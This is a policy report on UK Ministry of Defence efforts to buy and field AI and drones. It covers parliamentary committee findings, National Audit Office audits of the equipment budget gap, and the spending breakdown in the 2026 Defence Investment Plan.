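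Buying this way ties the ministry more closely to its suppliers. It has to pay for improvements that nobody has yet designed, and only the original company may be able to make them. Black's remedy was open architecture, a design with published interfaces that let other companies' software plug in. The ministry says it is building its next combat aircraft this way.

The committee called the procurement model encouraging but said it was too early to tell whether it would change anything. It also found "little mention of pace" in JSP 936, the ministry's AI policy. This criticism is rather weak, because JSP 936 is a policy on managing risk and the ministry had put its instructions about speed in the procurement model. Whether a policy mentions speed also doesn't show how quickly projects can follow it. The time that projects spend waiting for approval would be better evidence.

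Buying AI faster can conflict with testing it properly, however. Each round of spiral development may produce a retrained model that needs new tests. If testing an update takes longer than the few weeks that Stringer said a drone lasts on the battlefield, testing limits how fast the forces can adapt. The problem is small for software that sorts personnel records, because the risks are low and approval usually stays close to the project team. It is greatest for weapons, where speed matters most in wartime and the ministry has the strongest reasons to test.

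Soare argued that the ministry worries too much about purchases that go wrong and too little about the military capability it loses by waiting. Black saw good reasons for caution, including safety and politics, and noted that Ukraine takes more risks because its survival is at stake. Britain in peacetime has more time for testing than Ukraine does, but in a war its forces would quickly need many of the same systems. The best way to ease the tension between speed and caution is probably to hire more people who can test AI. Qualified people are already scarce across the ministry, and without enough testers, projects either slow down or go ahead with too little checking.

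Emma Lewell-Buck, who chaired the hearings, told the Commons when she presented the report in January 2025 that the House of Commons Defence Committee wanted progress within a strong ethical framework and with "a human in the loop". This usually means that a person approves each attack, which is stricter than the ministry's promise of "context-appropriate" human involvement. It is also hard to reconcile with the committee's best evidence that AI matters in war. Some of the Ukrainian drones it cited use AI to identify and attack targets when jamming cuts the link to the pilot, so no person approves the attack unless the pilot picked the target before losing contact.

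### What happened after the report

The Defence Committee asked the government to explain in its reply how the procurement model would get AI into service more regularly, what the ministry would do to change its culture, and when its planned network for sharing data and computing would be complete. The reply, *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025), came out on 4 April 2025, according to the parliamentary record, and the inquiry formally ended that September.

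The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 proposed a protected Defence AI Investment Fund, which could do much of what the committee wanted from its scaling fund. That October, Luke Pollard, a defence minister, answered an MP's question about the fund by reporting "good progress" on the parts that would make it up (Ministry of Defence, 2025). He said the ministry would confirm what the fund would cover when the government published its investment plan for defence, which then appeared months late.

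The Chief of the Defence Staff now commands the service heads, which supplies the authority that Stringer thought necessary. But the ministry announced this change before the committee reported, and it did not by itself make anyone responsible for AI.

The International Relations and Defence Committee's *SDR implementation* (2026) records the evidence that Rupert Pearce, the National Armaments Director, gave on 17 June 2026 about how the ministry was carrying out the Strategic Defence Review. Lord Robertson, who had led the review, chaired the hearing. He knew the subject well but also had a stake in the review's success.

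Two members of another Lords committee, the Industry and Regulators Committee, sat in. The transcript of *The relationship between the Government and the defence industry* (2026) shows that their committee had begun its own inquiry the week before by hearing from the heads of two trade bodies. Robertson later gave evidence to that committee, in a session published by UK Parliament.

That inquiry produced *Ready for action in 1,000 days?* in November 2026. The title refers to the defence secretary's warning that Britain must be ready to fight, or to deter an attack, in under three years. According to Forces News' *Want to be ready for war in 1,000 days?*, the peers called for faster procurement, less fear of new technology, easier access for small firms and better training. They also wanted a clear list of purchases planned for the next several years, and enough factory capacity to build and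 adapt uncrewed systems during a war.

The report covers the whole defence industry, not just AI, but most of these requests repeat what MPs had asked for in January 2025. The peers also wanted a "significant shift in the culture" of buying new technology. A cultural shift had been promised under the Integrated Procurement Model almost three years earlier, and the ministry was due to have the model in place nearly a year before the report.

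Some of the recent delay came from waiting for the investment plan and had little to do with procurement rules. In June 2026 Andrew Kinniburgh of the trade body Make UK Defence described "paralysis" among manufacturers waiting for the plan, and Forces News reported that some would-be suppliers had not survived the wait. *£11.8bn in 10 days* (Jones, 2026) reported that Wes Streeting, the new defence secretary, said in July that the plan had produced £11.8 billion of contracts in ten days. Contracts of that size take longer than ten days to negotiate, so many were probably close to ready and waiting for money. The drone maker Tekever has since won a contract worth up to £400 million to bring its AR5 into service, so at least one maker of uncrewed aircraft has moved past the prototype stage.

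In September 2026 the Scottish Affairs Committee warned that training in Scotland was not keeping pace with the defence industry's future needs (*MPs warn that Scotland's defence skills shortages must be addressed*, 2026). Two new technical colleges for defence are planned there, but the UK government will go ahead with only one unless the Scottish government matches its funding. The warning was about defence skills in general, and AI specialists are a small part of that workforce. A technical college is unlikely to train many of them.

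The government's reply to the peers is due in January 2027. Mike Martin, a Liberal Democrat member of the Commons Defence Committee, argues that the ministry should overhaul its late and over-budget programmes before it gets more money. In Forces News' *Lack of MOD procurement reform absolutely influenced defence spending, says MP*, he directly linked the lack of reform to decisions about the defence budget.

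## What have auditors found about the money for new equipment?

In January 2025, the Commons Defence Committee asked for a fund to take AI prototypes into service, paid for from the existing procurement budget. The Ministry of Defence had already admitted that its equipment budget was £16.9 billion short over ten years.

The figure comes from the Equipment Plan, the ten-year forecast that the ministry introduced in 2012 to assure Parliament that its spending was affordable. The National Audit Office (NAO) published a report alongside it every year until 2023. The auditors tested whether the ministry's cost forecasts and its assumptions about savings and delays were reasonable and consistent. The last of these reports, *The Equipment Plan 2023–2033* (2023), did not assess value for money or the ministry's policy choices.

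### From a small surplus to a large gap

In 2022 the ministry calculated that its equipment would cost £2.6 billion less than its budget. A year later it forecast costs of £305.5 billion against a budget of £288.6 billion. The £16.9 billion deficit was the largest since the equipment plan began. The budget had grown by £46.3 billion, but costs had grown by £65.7 billion.

Most of the increase was for nuclear weapons and ships. Costs at the Defence Nuclear Organisation rose by £38.2 billion, or 62%, largely because the ministry brought spending forward to keep the replacement nuclear deterrent on schedule. The Navy's costs rose by £16.4 billion. The ministry attributed £10.9 billion of the overall increase to inflation.

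Some of the Navy's increase came from a change in how it counted costs. It had previously included only what it could afford, but in 2023 it included the predicted cost of everything the government expected it to provide, and went from a £0.7 billion surplus to a £15.3 billion deficit. The Army still left out projects it could not afford. The ministry estimated that the Army might need around £12 billion more to do everything the government wanted, which would take the total gap to about £29 billion. The finances therefore probably worsened less in that year than the headline figure suggests, but the total gap was larger than that figure.

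The ministry estimated the gap at between £7.6 billion and £29.8 billion, depending on how various risks turned out. Exchange rates made the most difference. Even the top of the range left out £36.7 billion of risks that the ministry was tracking but thought unlikely.

The forecast also assumed that delays would push £18 billion of spending outside the ten years. The ministry subtracted this from equipment costs of £341.4 billion, along with another £17.9 billion for efficiencies and other cost reductions. Adjusting for delays is sensible because large projects often run late, but it makes a plan look more affordable when the ministry expects to deliver less of it on time.

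Several requirements were missing from the plan or had only part of their funding:

- The plan left out a long-range ground-launched weapon and a mid-life upgrade of the Meteor air-to-air missile, which could cost up to £2 billion.
- It also left out gaps that the Army had recorded in air defence, logistics, and command and intelligence systems.
- New classes of ship were in the plan, but would cost £5.9 billion more than their budgets.
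- The second phase of a mine-hunting programme was included, but the Navy had received no extra money for it.
- Directed energy weapons, such as lasers, had money only for an assessment phase.

The ministry replied that the figures were a snapshot from before its July 2023 Command Paper, which set out how it would equip the forces. The forecasts did date from the end of March. But the ministry had not yet worked out what the Command Paper would cost, and the NAO found that the plan omitted several things the paper called for. Newer figures would probably have shown a larger gap unless ministers had also made cuts.

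In March 2024 the PAC reported on the same plan and concluded that the ministry had no credible way to deliver the equipment the government wanted. The ministry had already decided to put off major cancellations until after the next government-wide spending review. The NAO called this understandable, but warned that the ministry might spend two more years paying for programmes it would then scrap.

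### AI and digital systems in the audits

The NAO did not discuss AI in its 2023 report. It mentioned drones only in a list of priorities emerging from the war in Ukraine, some of which the plan might not yet include.

The auditors said more about the computer systems and staff that AI needs. The government's projects watchdog had rated MODNet Evolve red, meaning that success appeared unachievable. The project was meant to keep the ministry's computer network running after its current contract ended. DE&S, the ministry's buying organisation, was short of data scientists. Strategic Command, which managed the forces' shared information systems, took 20% off its forecast equipment costs for 2023–24 because it expected delays. It also took 13% off its forecast for 2032–33, the last year of the plan, when no other part of the ministry took off more than 5%.

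The audit evidence closest to AI is slightly older and concerns the ministry's digital strategy. In October 2022 the NAO found that the ministry lacked a delivery plan that would show whether it was on track. In February 2023 the PAC found that the ministry was struggling with its largest digital programmes. Part of this work, a Secret cloud for the whole of defence, was still unfinished in June 2026, more than three years after its original deadline. The ministry was then promising a minimum version "later in 2026".

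### What an overcommitted budget means for new technology

It is reasonable to infer that new technology loses out when money is already committed to older programmes, although none of these audits shows that the funding gap stopped a particular AI purchase. In 2023 the ministry had committed 58% of its equipment budgets for the next two years. The Treasury had also ring-fenced nuclear spending, so savings had to come from the rest of the budget. Cancelling a warship under contract is expensive, but the ministry can drop a successful drone trial at little cost if there is no contract for the next stage.

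Software and small drones cost far less than submarines, so even a department this short of money can usually afford a trial. A likely result is many trials and few large orders. Witnesses described this pattern to the Commons Defence Committee, although slow contracts and a lack of skilled staff could also explain it.

Faster procurement might also make the budget harder to balance. If projects stopped running late, the ministry would have to add back some of the £18 billion it had deducted from its ten-year forecast costs to allow for delays.

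### The long wait for a new plan

The ministry last published a full Equipment Plan in November 2022. In 2023 it released only its affordability analysis and the supporting data, and it has not published a plan since. In a call for evidence, the PAC described the ministry's refusal to publish since 2023 as unacceptable. The committee's chair said Parliament had been denied a critical analysis of defence plans for two years, according to City AM's *Absence of defence spending plan 'entirely unsatisfactory'*. The government answered that a new Defence Investment Plan would replace the "old-style" Equipment Plan.

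It promised the new plan by autumn 2025. AsiaOne's *Britain sets out a plan for future defence* (2026) reported that the date passed while military leaders and the Treasury argued over the cost. On 7 June 2026 the PAC published a report that Beyond the Vote identifies as *MoD follow-up Spring 2026*. The committee warned that the delay was pushing up costs and damaging Britain's credibility with its allies, according to Public Finance's *Military spending plan delays undermine credibility with allies, PAC warns* (2026). It also said the ministry risked "squandering the opportunities provided by advances in technology", as Haynes (2026) reported in *Defence spending plan delay has left the UK less safe*.

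Three days later, *UK Government's plan to avoid defence scrutiny branded 'utter disgrace'* (Thomas, 2026) reported rumours that the government might try to avoid scrutiny of the plan. The PAC did question the ministry's senior officials about it on 16 July, a little over two weeks after publication.

### How much is for drones and AI?

The Ministry of Defence published *The Defence Investment Plan* on 30 June 2026. It covers £297.7 billion of spending over four years. Dan Jarvis, then defence secretary, told MPs in the ministry's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement* that it included £5 billion for "strike, protector and surveillance drones", though the list in the plan itself is broader.

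| Autonomous systems in the plan | Spending to 2029/30 |
|---|---|
| "Hybrid" naval fleet: uncrewed vessels and a new class of warship to control them | at least £1.3bn |
| Autonomous mine-hunting | £1.1bn |
| Cheap expendable systems and weapons, mainly for the Army | £400m |
| Uncrewed Systems Centre, including a drone-testing site | £310m |
| Army surveillance drones and other long-range reconnaissance | £310m |
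| Autonomous jets to fly with crewed fighters | £300m |
| Drones for aircraft carriers | almost £250m |
| Seabed protection | £230m |
| Armed drones to fly with Apache helicopters | £220m |
| One-way attack drones | at least £210m |
| Uncrewed ground vehicles | £150m |
| Small drones and other payloads launched from aircraft | £50m |

These items add up to about £4.8 billion. The rest of the "over £5 billion" presumably comes from items with no published price, such as a new taskforce for uncrewed systems. Nearly a quarter of the priced total is for mine-hunting. That is an improvement on 2023, when the second phase of the mine-hunting programme had no extra money, but few people would think of mine-hunting systems as strike or surveillance drones.

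Much of the money was not new either. A year earlier, the Ministry of Defence's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation* had promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems during this Parliament. If the two totals cover similar programmes, the increase is probably closer to £1 billion than £5 billion.

Spending labelled as AI is far smaller, at £300 million over four years, or about 0.1% of the whole plan. Project FRONTIER, which develops AI tools to support decisions, shares £100 million with related work. A further £80 million is for software to help Army commanders make decisions, and £20 million is for analysing underwater surveillance data. The remaining £100 million goes to Taskforce RAID, a team set up in June 2026 to get AI to the forces quickly. The plan calls RAID the "AI investment fund", which suggests that this is the protected fund the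 Strategic Defence Review proposed. RAID's £100 million averages £25 million a year, enough for a series of trials but probably not for large orders.

The £300 million excludes AI inside larger programmes, such as a £1.8 billion network to connect sensors with weapons. A separate table on new technology lists about £3.6 billion for "AI and autonomy" over the four years, and £3.9 billion for "Other", its largest category. The "AI and autonomy" figure is the closest the ministry has come to providing the annual AI spending figures that the Lords committee requested, but it doesn't separate AI from autonomous vehicles.

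### Is the new plan affordable?

The Defence Investment Plan gives the ministry £15 billion more spending power than its previous settlement. Defence officials had reportedly asked for £28 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Drones, fighters, armored vehicles* (2026). The Public Accounts Committee's *Affordability of the Defence Investment Plan* (2026) records its July hearing, where the chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, said that £6.8 billion of the £15 billion depended on cuts to other departments and that the government had yet to explain where another £4.7 billion would come from. By his arithmetic, only £3.5 billion was new money. Jeremy Pocklington, the ministry's permanent secretary, said he had permission to spend the full amount and that finding the money was the Treasury's job. He also said that only £11.6 billion of the £15 billion was extra cash.

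A more immediate problem is that the ministry has to save £10.7 billion over the same four years, and £8.4 billion of that relies on plans it describes as of "lower maturity". It has set aside just under £5 billion for contingencies, which also has to cover inflation and overruns. If most of these savings fail to appear, the contingency will not be enough. The ministry has a ring-fenced fund to help find savings, but describes it as a one-off £500 million in one chapter and £500 million a year in another.

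The ministry seems to have learned from the old plan. It says it will start work on new equipment only when the permanent secretary judges it affordable within the whole programme. This should prevent some unfunded promises like those the auditors found in 2023. It could also delay a useful new technology that appears halfway through a budget period, unless the ministry keeps some money uncommitted.

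Partly for that reason, the ministry has left some of its budget for 2030 to 2035 unallocated. Pocklington told the committee that he did not know which drones the forces should be buying in five years' time. Tan Dhesi, the chair of the Commons Defence Committee, asked what companies deciding whether to build factories and hire staff would get from the plan that they would not get from an ordinary four-year settlement. He said they wanted the detail that the old Equipment Plan had provided. It makes little sense to choose a drone model for 2033 now, but the ministry could publish a rough budget for drones in that year.

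In its October 2026 annual report, the PAC questioned whether the ministry could manage its growing budget "without significant reform". According to Forces News' *MOD under scrutiny by MPs*, the committee pointed to £6.1 billion of assets under construction for which the ministry had not kept adequate accounting records.

The NAO published its audit of the new plan in November. The auditors criticised the lack of detail after 2030 and warned of a "bow wave" of spending pressure, according to Aviation Week's *UK Defense Plans Lack Detail After 2030, Auditors Warn*. A bow wave is a build-up of costs that a department has pushed into later years. It could affect AI and autonomy, because the ministry plans to raise spending on them from £380 million in 2026/27 to £1.3 billion in 2029/30, the last year with a detailed budget.
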